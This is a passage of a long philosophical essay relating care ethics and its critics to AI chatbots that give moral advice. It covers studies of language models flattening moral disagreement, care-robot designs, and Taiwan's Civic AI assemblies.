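Black feminists had already been making this criticism. The poet and essayist Audre Lorde pointed out in 1980 that mothers who love their children equally may fear different things for them, a difference that attention to "the mother" in general would not reveal. White women may worry that their sons will grow up to side with the patriarchy, she wrote, while Black women worry that somebody will drag their children from a car and shoot them.

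The anthropologist Carol Stack studied Black Americans who had moved back from northern cities to the rural South. In a 1986 essay, she reported that the men and women reasoned in similar ways about what they owed their families. Her study was small, but it is a good reason to doubt that a difference between men's and women's moral reasoning, found mostly among white Americans, holds everywhere.

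The charge applies less clearly to Gilligan than to Noddings. The women in Gilligan's abortion study came from different ethnic groups and social classes, so she didn't simply leave other groups out. But the varied sample helps little if she was listening for a single voice in what the women said.

None of these critics has to reject care. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes an ethic of caring in African American communities that values emotion, empathy and each person's own way of expressing herself. Care ethicists can accept all this and, like Tronto, stop making claims about what women are like. They lose little by this, since the average differences between men and women are small.

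Replacing "women" with "carers" doesn't solve the whole problem. A daughter who has given up her job to look after her father is a carer, and so is the migrant worker she pays to sit with him at night. They may disagree about the worker's hours, so a theory meant to represent carers still needs to specify which carers.

### Arrogant and loving perception

María Lugones, an Argentine-born philosopher, tried to explain how people come to misperceive those they love. She started from Marilyn Frye's distinction between *arrogant perception* and *loving perception* in *The Politics of Reality* (1983). In arrogant perception, a person sees others in terms of how they can help or hinder him. In loving perception, he recognises that the other person has interests of her own, which he can't discover by consulting his own wishes and fears.

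In her 1987 essay *Playfulness, "World"-Travelling, and Loving Perception*, Lugones applies the distinction to her own family. As a girl, she had learned to think that loving her mother went together with being served by her, and she didn't want to become like her mother. Frye's advice to respect the other person's independence wasn't enough to repair this, because people can leave someone alone without loving her. Lugones complains that white American women often treated women of colour this way, by ignoring them.

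Lugones's remedy is to travel to the other person's "world". A *world*, in her sense, is a real, inhabited social setting in which people understand themselves and one another in a particular way. The same person can be different in different worlds. Lugones was playful among people who shared her culture, but people in the Anglo world found her serious, and she came to think that neither group was simply mistaken. Travelling to her mother's world meant learning how her mother saw herself and how Lugones appeared in that world.

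This seems to contradict Young, who thinks nobody can take another's standpoint. But Lugones's traveller goes among others instead of imagining their lives from home. She lets them have opinions about her and is prepared to look foolish. She could learn a great deal this way without ever seeing things exactly as they do. Lugones also warns that some people travel like conquerors and learn nothing, because they go there to win.

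Good intentions don't guarantee loving perception. Mariana Ortega's *Being Lovingly, Knowingly Ignorant* describes people who claim to know and love women of colour but whose arrogant perception produces ignorance about them. Mulaj (2024), in *World-Traveling to the Servants’ Quarters*, makes a similar criticism of Lugones, and argues that her essay uses the work of servants to develop its idea of world-travelling and then erases the servants. If Mulaj is right, an author can pay close attention to one neglected person, such as her mother, while treating others as background.

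### Rule in the name of care

The philosopher Uma Narayan makes the most political version of the charge. In *Colonialism and Its Others* (1995), she asks how so many ordinary people in the colonising countries came to regard empire as a duty. They had economic motives, but she thinks they rarely justified colonialism or slavery by crude self-interest alone. They said they were looking after people. Missionaries were saving souls, employers were teaching the value of hard work, and attempts to change how "native women" dressed and lived were supposed to improve the women's morals.

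Narayan argues that the colonisers' language of care mainly served to make domination acceptable to the colonisers themselves. Both colonisers and colonised knew they were in a relationship, but they described it very differently. She says care ethicists are right that people depend on one another, but they also need to ask who gets to describe the dependence and define the needs.

Care ethics can condemn colonial rule on the grounds that the colonisers didn't really care. They failed Tronto's test of responsiveness, since they didn't ask people what they wanted and often punished those who objected. But many colonisers sincerely thought of themselves as carers, so sincerity can't be the test of care.

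Asking the other person isn't always enough either. A servant would be foolish to tell his master that he is unhappy, even if asked. People can correct those who look after them only if it is safe to do so, which requires some justice between them first. Wilson (1988) similarly argued in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?* that receiving another person's reality isn't enough to produce a moral society when people do it within an oppressive system.

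Narayan doesn't conclude that justice should replace care, because most liberal theorists who used the language of rights also had no difficulty endorsing colonialism. She quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that Britain's West Indian colonies were hardly countries, just places where England found it convenient to produce sugar and coffee. She doubts that cultivating sympathy or reason, however carefully, will necessarily free people from such ideas. In her view, the ideas usually give way when the people they harm challenge them.

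She thinks justice and care can each provide "enabling conditions" for the other. Slave narratives helped the cause of rights by making readers attend to suffering they had preferred to ignore. To show how justice can help care, she cites evidence that many families in India gave daughters less food and medical care than sons, apparently without meaning to. These families had plenty of close relationships, but the girls needed daughters to count for more.

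Tronto's reply goes beyond asking people about their needs. According to Heier (2018), in *Critical insights of postcolonial theory to a political take on care*, she thinks care should change what counts as knowledge and whose voice matters, and that it isn't enough to invite excluded people into a discussion whose terms others have set. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* (2020) is similarly hopeful, treating care ethicists and postcolonial feminists as potential allies even though critics have called their theories incompatible. The alliance is plausible, but it makes care ethics depend on a prior view about who has been unfairly silenced.

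### Do principles erase less?

Care ethicists have long made the same charge against their rivals. They say that abstract principles leave out the differences between people, because a principle about "persons" is not about anyone in particular.

O'Neill's answer is that critics confuse abstraction with what she calls *idealisation*. Abstraction leaves out some of what is true, while idealisation adds something that may be false. Let *A* be "Maya has a brother", *B* be "he has lost his job" and *C* be "he has plenty of money to pay for help". Then:

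- Abstraction goes from "*A* and *B*" to *A*.
- Idealisation goes from *A* to "*A* and *C*".

Abstraction leaves out some facts about people, which can never lead from truth to falsehood. Idealisation can, because it attributes qualities to people that they may not have. O'Neill thinks that much of what people dislike about the "abstract individual" of moral theory is idealisation. For example, a theorist who assumes that everyone is self-sufficient denies their dependence on others rather than just leaving it out.

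This is a good defence of abstract principles, but abstraction is riskier when we describe a case. If Maya leaves out her brother's job, everything she says may still be true, but readers tend to fill gaps with whatever is normal. They will probably picture a man with a salary, and so idealise a case that Maya had only described abstractly.

Habermas protects difference in another way, by requiring a real discussion. He does so partly because taking part is the best way for people to stop others from distorting their interests. He also thinks that others may question how a person describes those interests. Young would agree that people should speak for themselves, but her *Social Difference as a Political Resource* argues against including them merely as undifferentiated citizens, as though they had to set aside their social position.

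The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib tried to combine the two sides. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, she uses the dispute between Kohlberg and Gilligan to distinguish two ways of regarding a person. We can see someone as a *generalized other*, a moral person with the same rights as ourselves, or as a *concrete other*, a unique individual with a life history, needs and limitations.

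Benhabib argues that judges who use only the generalized standpoint can't carry out their own test, which is to ask whether they would accept a verdict if they changed places with the other party. If they know nothing particular about Maya's brother, they don't know what his place is, and they are likely to fill it with someone familiar. Abbott (2023), in *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*, explains that Benhabib calls this *substitutionalist universalism*, and that in her view Enlightenment philosophers took the male head of a household as the model for everybody.

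Susan Moller Okin, another feminist philosopher, defended impartial theories against this kind of objection in 1989. John Rawls had asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Okin argued that they can only do this by considering everyone's position in turn, which takes a good deal of empathy. Her reply makes Rawls's theory seem much less cold, but it doesn't explain how people would find out what the other positions are like. They might guess very badly, as Young's respondents in Oregon did.

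Benhabib's alternative is *interactive universalism*, the view that everyone is entitled to respect, but that anyone making a moral judgement has to start from people's differences and include as many actual perspectives as they can. She thinks this matters particularly in family disputes, where the parties may agree on the principles and still see the facts differently. One may see a lack of generosity where another sees a legitimate right not to do something. Maya and her brother could easily disagree in this way.

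The combination is attractive but has two weaknesses. Nancy Fraser, a political philosopher, raises the possibility that the available ways of speaking mostly express the point of view of dominant groups, in which case someone could take part in the conversation and still find it hard to say what was wrong. Abbott adds that Benhabib uses the reflective, secular outlook of the modern West to decide which cultural practices are morally acceptable, and so treats more traditional moral systems as inferior. The colonisers Narayan describes also thought they were well placed to judge which customs were backward.

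Principles are no safer than care if the judge applying them misunderstands the other person. They can usefully require the judge to give that person a hearing, but someone still has to find out what he would say.

### Two people to get wrong

Maya's chatbot could make all three mistakes in a single reply. It could tell her that her brother "probably feels guilty" because she would feel guilty in his place. It could call her a burnt-out carer and give her the advice that suits most of them, although she may love looking after her father and be angry only about money. And it could agree that her father would be better off in a home, when the people who say so are the ones who would be relieved by the move.

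The chatbot can also misunderstand both Maya and her brother, and the errors add up. Let *b* be the brother's real situation, *m* the situation as Maya sees it and *c* the situation as the chatbot pictures it. If these could be put on a scale, the chatbot's total error would be

*c* − *b* = (*c* − *m*) + (*m* − *b*)

The first part is the chatbot's misreading of Maya, and the second is Maya's misreading of her brother. The chatbot can reduce the first part nearly to zero by asking Maya questions. It would then have a very accurate picture of what Maya thinks of her brother, but that could still be a poor picture of him.

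Responsiveness can therefore correct only the first part, and Noddings's insistence on the other person's reality doesn't help the brother much when nothing he does can reach the system. Spelman distinguishes perceiving someone from imagining her. A person one perceives keeps supplying new information, whether or not one wants it, while an imagined person never responds. The brother in the chatbot's reply is imagined, and Maya had already partly imagined him before the chatbot started.

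Asking Maya questions may still reduce her share of the error a little. M revised her opinion of her daughter-in-law without learning anything new, and Maya might do the same if the chatbot asked what her brother would say about the last few months. She might remember that he sounded odd on the phone. But this evidence about him is limited to what Maya noticed and remembered, and a fluent chatbot could easily turn it into a moving speech he would never make. The speech might do more harm than having no account from him, because Maya could feel that she had heard his side.

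Lugones's world-travelling isn't available to the chatbot either. It may have learned from thousands of accounts by men who lost their jobs, and could guess from them that this man is ashamed, or that he has more time than before. The accounts are useful for deciding what to ask him, but taking them as answers would treat him as interchangeable with anyone who fits the description, before he has had a chance to say which parts of it fit.

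The father is in a harder position because he may be able to say on Tuesday that he wants to stay at home and be unable to explain it on Wednesday. Young's advice to ask him is still good, but someone will have to interpret his answer, and both his children have something to gain from how they interpret it. The chatbot can at least ask Maya what he wanted before he was ill, and keep that separate from what would be convenient now.

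The chatbot can help the brother mostly through how it writes about him. "You've told me he only comes on Sundays" is better than "he only comes on Sundays", because it allows that he may tell the story differently. If Maya asks what he is thinking, the chatbot can offer a couple of conflicting possibilities. It could also help her think of a question for him that isn't a disguised accusation. "How have you been managing since you lost your job?" would be a good one, but Maya would have to be the one to think of it.

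## Whether language models flatten moral differences between people

The chatbot is simulating a person when Maya asks what her brother would say, and judging a case when she asks whether she was wrong. Researchers have found signs of flattening in both tasks, but only the evidence about judging bears directly on whether a machine's moral judgements are good.

### Speaking for a group

Some researchers and companies hope to save money by surveying language models instead of people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well this works. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. In the summer of 2023, they told four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of one of 16 groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision.

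The researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

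When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border. Most blind people would presumably discuss the issue itself. Similarly, Young's Oregon respondents imagined being disabled instead of asking disabled people. Wang and colleagues suggest that models answer this way because online text rarely records who wrote it, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it.

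The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers from each group onto a five-point scale, the GPT models' answers tended to fall on only three points. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while the human participants pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same ones. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so unusual answers tend to disappear. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

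These models are old, and the misportrayal didn't show up when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The assigned identity made little difference there. For Maya, the study is mainly a warning about asking a chatbot to write her brother's side of the quarrel, because it may portray him the way other people describe unemployed men.

### When people split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 people read Maya's story, and 60 think she did nothing wrong while 40 think she did. If a model always gives the majority verdict, its answers will match the view of the 60 and never include the view of the other 40.

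It also gets the best possible score for agreement. If *q* is the share of its replies that give the majority verdict, the chance that a reply matches the view of a randomly chosen reader is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

If 60% of people give one verdict on a case and 40% give the other, a model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that gave the two verdicts in the same proportions as people would agree only 52% of the time. Developers who reward a model for matching individual people's verdicts therefore also reward it for dropping the minority view, whether or not they mean to.

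Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how far models do this. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum behind the both-sides test, with about 32 human verdicts on each, and had a model reword them to make them harder to recognise. They then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, and calculated

gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's replies that did|

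A model that always cleared Maya would have a gap of 0.4 on her case. The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and about 0.28 for the Claude models. Gaps were small when nearly everyone agreed. In the most divided cases, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar flattening in what models recommend doing. It compared 25 models with people. Where people split evenly between two options, many models recommended the same option almost every time, which put them close to 50 percentage points away from the human split, the largest gap possible.

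These comparisons are between one judge and many. A sensible friend would also give Maya the same answer if she asked 32 times, and would be less useful to her if the answer changed at random. So a narrow spread doesn't prove that a model judged any particular case badly. It does mean that a chatbot can give Maya a confident verdict on a case that divides thoughtful people, with no sign that the case was close.

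The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their judgements. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
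| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that mentioning a value such as care is different from choosing it. The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from advice forums and made them choose between two options in each. GPT-4o had already labelled each option with the main value behind it, and the researchers had grouped these values into four families. When the four families competed, all three models chose "benevolence and connection" least often, and they consistently preferred "exploration and growth" to it.

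Chen and colleagues didn't compare these choices with people's, so their results can't show that the models undervalue relationships. An option can also reflect more than one value. Still, a model with these preferences might write warmly about Maya's father and then advise her to take the job abroad.

### Is a second chatbot a second opinion?

Maya could ask several chatbots, as she might ask several friends. This would help most if they differed as much as friends do. When Russo and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all their models, the average gap fell only to 0.22. It was still about 0.3 in the most divided cases, so the models must have leaned the same way much of the time.

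The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. The researchers scored similarity as in MORPH-1K, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

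These numbers are far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers, partly because random pairs mostly answer different requests. Two people writing about time would also use many of the same words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains.

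People also reuse metaphors, and have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has a human comparison, so nobody knows how much of this sameness is peculiar to machines. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the moral verdicts of language models with those of people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each judged 500 short moral cases, and three people from a pool of five judged each case. The models agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts and the people on 88%, which is hardly a difference.

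The reasons differed more. Anyone who called an act wrong in the everyday cases had to choose the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and gratitude. The researchers measured the overlap between two choices as

overlap = principles both chose ÷ principles either chose

If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and justice, they share one of three considerations, so the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.42 between people and 0.69 between the three models, but only 0.35 between people and models when four smaller models were included. Five annotators are too few to represent humanity, but the result suggests that matching verdicts can rest on different reasons, and that these three models tend to give the same reasons.

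Other studies have found that models disagree. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's earlier study of the Reddit forum, models often blamed different people. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) asked 20 models about moral attitudes in different countries. In 70% of the cases where the models conflicted, they split into two camps, typically one permissive and one restrictive. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies vary systematically in how they weigh values such as loyalty, though it calls its results preliminary because it used few questions.

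The claim that all models share one morality is therefore too strong. Maya may learn something by asking a second chatbot, especially if it disagrees with the first, but if they agree, she shouldn't treat their answers as independent evidence.

### Across languages and cultures

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from the same stories in different languages. The leading models' morals were much more alike across languages than people's. For one story, GPT-4o's moral contained the idea of justice in 12 of 14 languages, and Gemini's in 7. Two smaller models' morals varied more than people's, but they also matched people's less well, so the extra variety was probably just a result of poor quality.

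Surveys and thought experiments provide similar evidence. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international survey data and found that they gave a uniform and rather liberal picture of what different countries accept, although it tested models as old as GPT-2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. The choices of larger models followed people's overall preferences but exaggerated them, almost always favouring options that people only tended to favour.

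Yet models sometimes judge differently in different languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), models' ratings varied across nine languages about eight times as much for some ambiguous stories as for others. For example, models judged a state that preys on its citizens more harshly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the language of a dilemma from the language a model writes its reasoning in. Across 13 models working in English and Chinese, the language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma.

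Varying moral judgements by language is not the same as respecting differences between people. A woman who writes to a chatbot in Hindi may have lived in Leeds all her life and strongly disapprove of corrupt officials. If the chatbot judges corruption more leniently because she writes in Hindi, it has treated her as a typical Hindi speaker without learning anything about her.

### Why scale matters

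Suppose 1,000 people have a quarrel like Maya's and each asks a different friend. If 60% of the friends side with the person asking, about 400 people will hear that they were wrong. If all 1,000 ask the same chatbot and it always gives the majority verdict, none of them will.

This matters more when the majority is mistaken. If the 1,000 people had asked friends, 400 would have heard the better view and some might have passed it on, but with the chatbot they all make the same mistake, and none of their brothers gets an apology. A few companies' chatbots now have hundreds of millions of users between them, so a slight bias in one model can affect more quarrels than any newspaper columnist could.

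Uniformity also has advantages. Friends sometimes give terrible advice, and a chatbot that is reliably right about clear cases would spare people a lot of it. Russo and colleagues found that models' judgements match people's well in those cases. Uniformity is mainly a problem in cases where people disagree.

If friends push people's values in different directions, their influences largely cancel out across a population, but even a small influence adds up when everyone receives it from the same source. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written reply. The conversations shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. A temporary shift in questionnaire answers is weak evidence of lasting change, though consulting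 a chatbot every evening would keep renewing the shift.

### Would a personalised adviser do better?

If the problem is that everyone gets the same answer, one remedy is to give people different answers. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a variety of values. Under *distributional pluralism*, its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Under *steerable pluralism*, it can adopt a particular set of values on request. Under *Overton pluralism*, it sets out the full range of reasonable answers. The table applies these to the case that splits people 60 to 40, and assumes that a steerable model adopts its user's existing view.

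| How the model answers | Users who hear their own verdict | Replies that include the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the majority | 60% | None |
| In the same proportions as people, at random | 52% | 40% |
| With the user's own view | 100% | 40% |
| By setting out both views | All, alongside the opposite one | All |

The model whose answers match its user's view satisfies everyone, but it presents the minority view only to people who already hold it. Even the model that always gives the majority view exposes 40% of its users to a view they don't already hold.

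A developer also has to find out what a user's values are, and guessing them from her group doesn't seem to work. Russo and colleagues gave a model either forum members' self-reported age and gender or a profile, including politics, inferred from where they posted. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.25 without a profile. Such guesses also repeat the error that Wang and colleagues found. A chatbot could ask Maya whether she puts family first, instead of assuming so from a stereotype of middle-aged Catholics.

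Giving the model values directly worked much better. For each topic, such as family, Russo and colleagues estimated how often people appealed to each of the 60 values. For each verdict, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge the case by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and in the most divided cases from 31 to 5. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Using six broad moral categories instead of the 60 values brought no improvement.

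This is a large measured benefit and useful evidence that models can judge by values they don't usually emphasise. (Only 13 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed had tested steerability.) But the values came from the same forum comments as the verdicts to be matched, which made matching them easier. The experiment also measured how closely the model's judgements resembled a crowd's, not an individual's. Each reply used values drawn at random, so Maya would probably get advice based on someone else's values, and the experiment didn't test whether the advice helped anyone.

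A chatbot can use a person's values and still disagree with her. Suppose the chatbot asks Maya what she values, and she says that honesty and family matter most. It could tell her that, if she values honesty, she might owe her brother a franker account of why she stopped, though she may not enjoy hearing it. If it only told her what someone with those values would like to hear, she would lose the outside view she came for.

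It is hard to see how a chatbot could question Maya's values while using them as its standard. If she believed that caring for parents was a daughter's job, a friend would ask where she got that idea. A chatbot that adopted her values would instead excuse her brother from helping and tell her to keep going, even if she was exhausted.

Personalised verdicts are also unfair to whoever isn't in the conversation. Maya's chatbot would judge her brother by her values rather than his own. If he had a personalised chatbot too, each of them could be told that the other was in the wrong, and this time the contradiction would be deliberate. Personalisation is much safer for advice about what to do next, since a daughter who can't bear the thought of a care home needs different suggestions from one who can.

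In its verdict, the chatbot could tell Maya that people would disagree about her case, give the best reason on each side, and say which it rates as stronger. Russo and colleagues suggest research on replies that combine several perspectives, since most users see only one reply. Somebody would still have to decide which perspectives are reasonable, because a popular view can be cruel. The reply would also describe strangers' views on cases like Maya's, and her brother's view might not be among them.

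## Attempts to build care into AI systems and the limits they meet

Engineers and philosophers were designing machines based on care ethics long before people began asking chatbots about family quarrels. Their designs differ in whom the machine should care for, who checks it, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

The early work concerned robots for hospitals and nursing homes. In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed that designers begin with a particular care practice and work out how a good carer shows each of Tronto's four elements in it. When a nurse lifts a patient out of bed by hand, for example, she also notices when he winces, and he learns whether he can trust her. Van Wynsberghe compared a robot that lifts the patient by itself with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears. Both protect her back, but only the exoskeleton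 keeps her in contact with the patient and responsible for him.

The exoskeleton doesn't save staff time, though, and staff shortages are the usual reason for wanting care robots. Some patients might also prefer a machine to a stranger's hands, so a hospital that took responsiveness seriously would ask them.

*In A Different Code* (Cohn, 2020) argues that care-centred AI should help people care for one another instead of replacing their relationships. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*, a report on a meeting in Oxford in March 2026, describes a wearable device that alerts carers when its wearer may be having a seizure, so that a person can come. For Maya, the equivalent would be a chatbot that helps her have a better conversation with her brother.

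### Deciding about people nobody meets

Many AI systems now make decisions about people whom nobody involved will ever meet. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas‑Galaviz and Martin, 2023) uses the term *moral distance* for whatever separates decision-makers from the people they affect, and argues that it makes treating those people badly easier. Some of this distance is physical, temporal or cultural. The rest comes from bureaucracy, where people defer to a superior, do one small part of a long process, or follow a principle without looking at the case.

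The main example is Amazon, which used an algorithm to rate its delivery drivers and fired some of them by automated email. The app had rated the work of one of them, a mother, as "great". Former managers said the system took too little account of drivers' everyday difficulties. A manager who had driven her route would have understood what a late delivery meant there, and would have had to speak to her before firing her.

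Villegas‑Galaviz and Martin recommend that developers think about four ideas from care ethics: people's dependence on one another, their circumstances, their vulnerability, and their need for a voice. They insist that this is not a checklist, because ticking off principles is one of the habits that create moral distance. But without a checklist, it is hard to tell whether a company has acted on these ideas, since it could consider people's vulnerability and still fire them by email.

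Voice is the easiest of the four to enforce, because a company can let drivers tell a person their side before it dismisses them. (Lawyers required judges to hear both sides long before care ethics existed.)

Distance does make favouritism harder, as Villegas‑Galaviz and Martin acknowledge. A depot manager who knows his drivers may forgive the ones he likes. Appeals carry a similar risk, because a driver with a moving story might get special treatment, like the sick child in Batson's experiment, and keep her job while a shy colleague with the same record loses his. A sensible compromise is to get close to people when gathering the facts and step back when weighing them. Maya's chatbot can get close to her, but it is as distant from her brother as the algorithm was from the drivers.

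### A machine with its user's values

Paternalism is a bigger problem than distance for a care robot that lives with one old person. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed a system that decides when to remind patients to take their medicine and when to tell a doctor that they haven't. They score each possible response on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for a strong fulfilment. For example, they could score the possible responses to a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons when the likely complications are not too serious.

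| Response | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep trying to persuade him | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If the scores are simply added up, persuasion wins by 1 to 0. But suppose autonomy counts *w* times as much as each of the other duties. Accepting the refusal then wins when

2*w* − 2 > 2 − *w*

which means when *w* is greater than 4/3. So the answer changes if the patient cares only a third more about his autonomy than about each of the other two. The Andersons relied on the intuitions of ethics experts to decide which response is right.

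Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, thinks it is paternalistic for experts alone to decide how a care system should weigh a patient's values. She proposes a *moral avatar*, a system that acts as an extension of its user's moral character. Designers would first interview old people to find out which values matter to them in care. The system would then ask its user questions that bring those values into conflict, such as how soon it should intervene if the user hasn't moved for a while. It would build a profile of the user's values from the answers and keep revising it during use. The user could override the system at any time. The system would also monitor itself, report faults and switch itself off if it became unsafe.

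The avatar has to ask the people it cares for, which is a good answer to the charge that carers project their own needs onto others. Some writers object that old people who value their independence have misunderstood care, because care always involves dependence. Misselhorn finds this objection patronising, and Tronto's standard of responsiveness supports her.

The override is weaker protection than it seems. Misselhorn says the avatar doesn't take decisions away from its user, because it acts when she can't decide for herself, but she can't correct it then either. If she is unconscious on her kitchen floor, she can't tell the avatar that it has misjudged whether she would want an ambulance. She depends on having answered its questions well in advance, and people often don't know what they would want in a crisis.

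Misselhorn also restricts the avatar to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, so it wouldn't suit Maya's father. She thinks a home care system can usually focus on one person, because relatives can look after themselves. This is reasonable when the avatar acts on that person's behalf, such as by deciding whether to remind them about a pill. But it is a bad way to judge a quarrel, because Maya's avatar would hold her brother to her values.

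### Civic AI

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green have a more political design, which they call Civic AI. They want communities to control the systems that affect them. Their "6-Pack of Care" consists of six principles, five of which correspond to phases of care in Tronto's work. (She later added a fifth phase, "caring with", to the original four.)

| Principle | Tronto's phase | What the designers propose |
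|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Find out what the people closest to a problem have noticed |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Make public commitments, with penalties for breaking them |
| Competence | Care-giving | Audit the system and build in automatic "circuit breakers" |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Let the community write the tests, and answer anyone who challenges a result |
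| Solidarity | Caring with | Share standards and let people take their data elsewhere |
| Symbiosis | None | Keep each system small, local and temporary |

The sixth principle uses the Shinto idea of a *kami*, the spirit of a particular place. Civic AI's manifesto says that the spirit of a river has no ambition to manage the forest. Similarly, a school or a clinic could have its own AI system, with a cap on its resources, an expiry date and no power to take on new tasks without the community's permission. People could inspect it, challenge its decisions and switch it off.

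The project's Civic AI FAQ doesn't require machines to feel care. It turns some common criticisms of care ethics into safety features. Parochialism becomes a limit on what a system may do, and self-effacement becomes a willingness to be shut down. Gilligan thought self-effacement was bad for women, but it is much less worrying in a machine, unless the machine has interests of its own. The FAQ acknowledges that limits can make a system insular, and that the community still needs the rights that liberal democracies protect.

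### The 447 citizens

Tang's main example is an assembly on scam advertisements. In 2024, fake videos of trusted public figures were persuading people in Taiwan to hand over money. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people, and a lottery chose 447 who reflected the country's population. They met online in 44 rooms of about ten. AI software transcribed the discussions and summarised the arguments. The citizens chose what to recommend, including that platforms should share liability for victims' losses. Amendments passed within months.

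According to Tang, 85% of the participants endorsed the main package and the rest said they could live with it. Tang also reports that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year. Both figures come from someone who promotes the method, and the fall followed a new law that a government could have passed without consulting anyone, so it doesn't show how much the assembly contributed. But the assembly gave victims of fraud a say in the remedy, which matters to Tronto whether or not it made the law more effective.

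The people made the decisions, and the machine helped them follow the discussion. This is much safer than asking AI for a verdict. A summary can still mislead by leaving out an awkward argument, but in a group of ten, the person who made the argument can point out the omission.

Civic AI also looks for proposals that appeal across groups, a practice it calls *bridging*. A simple version multiplies together the levels of support in each group. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. Everyone in the larger group supports proposal A, but nobody in the smaller group does. Proposal B is supported by 70% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one.

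| Proposal | Overall support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| B | 69% | 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46 |

A would win a majority vote, but B has the higher bridging score. Bridging protects minorities that take part, but not people who are missing altogether. The FAQ cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta redirected the scam advertisements to nearby countries without such rules after Taiwan changed its law. If so, the decision affected people in places like Japan, none of whom were in the 44 rooms. The FAQ adds that Japan is now preparing a similar law. The case shows how care for one community can leave its neighbours worse off, even when the community has done everything right.

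Assemblies also deal with people as members of groups. In a talk on archive.tw (July 2026), Tang describes a mother's love as love for *this* baby, not for any baby of a certain kind. No assembly could know Maya's brother in this way, but it could include people who have lost a job or had relatives complain about them. They could write tests for chatbots that give family advice, and such tests might make a chatbot more likely to ask about the brother.

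### Can care resist money?

The Institute for Ethics in AI lists Tronto's keynote at the Oxford meeting as "From care loop to solidarity: name the unhealth" and reports that she urged people to think of AI as an institution, not as a tool. If we do, we need to ask who runs it and who profits, as well as whether it works.

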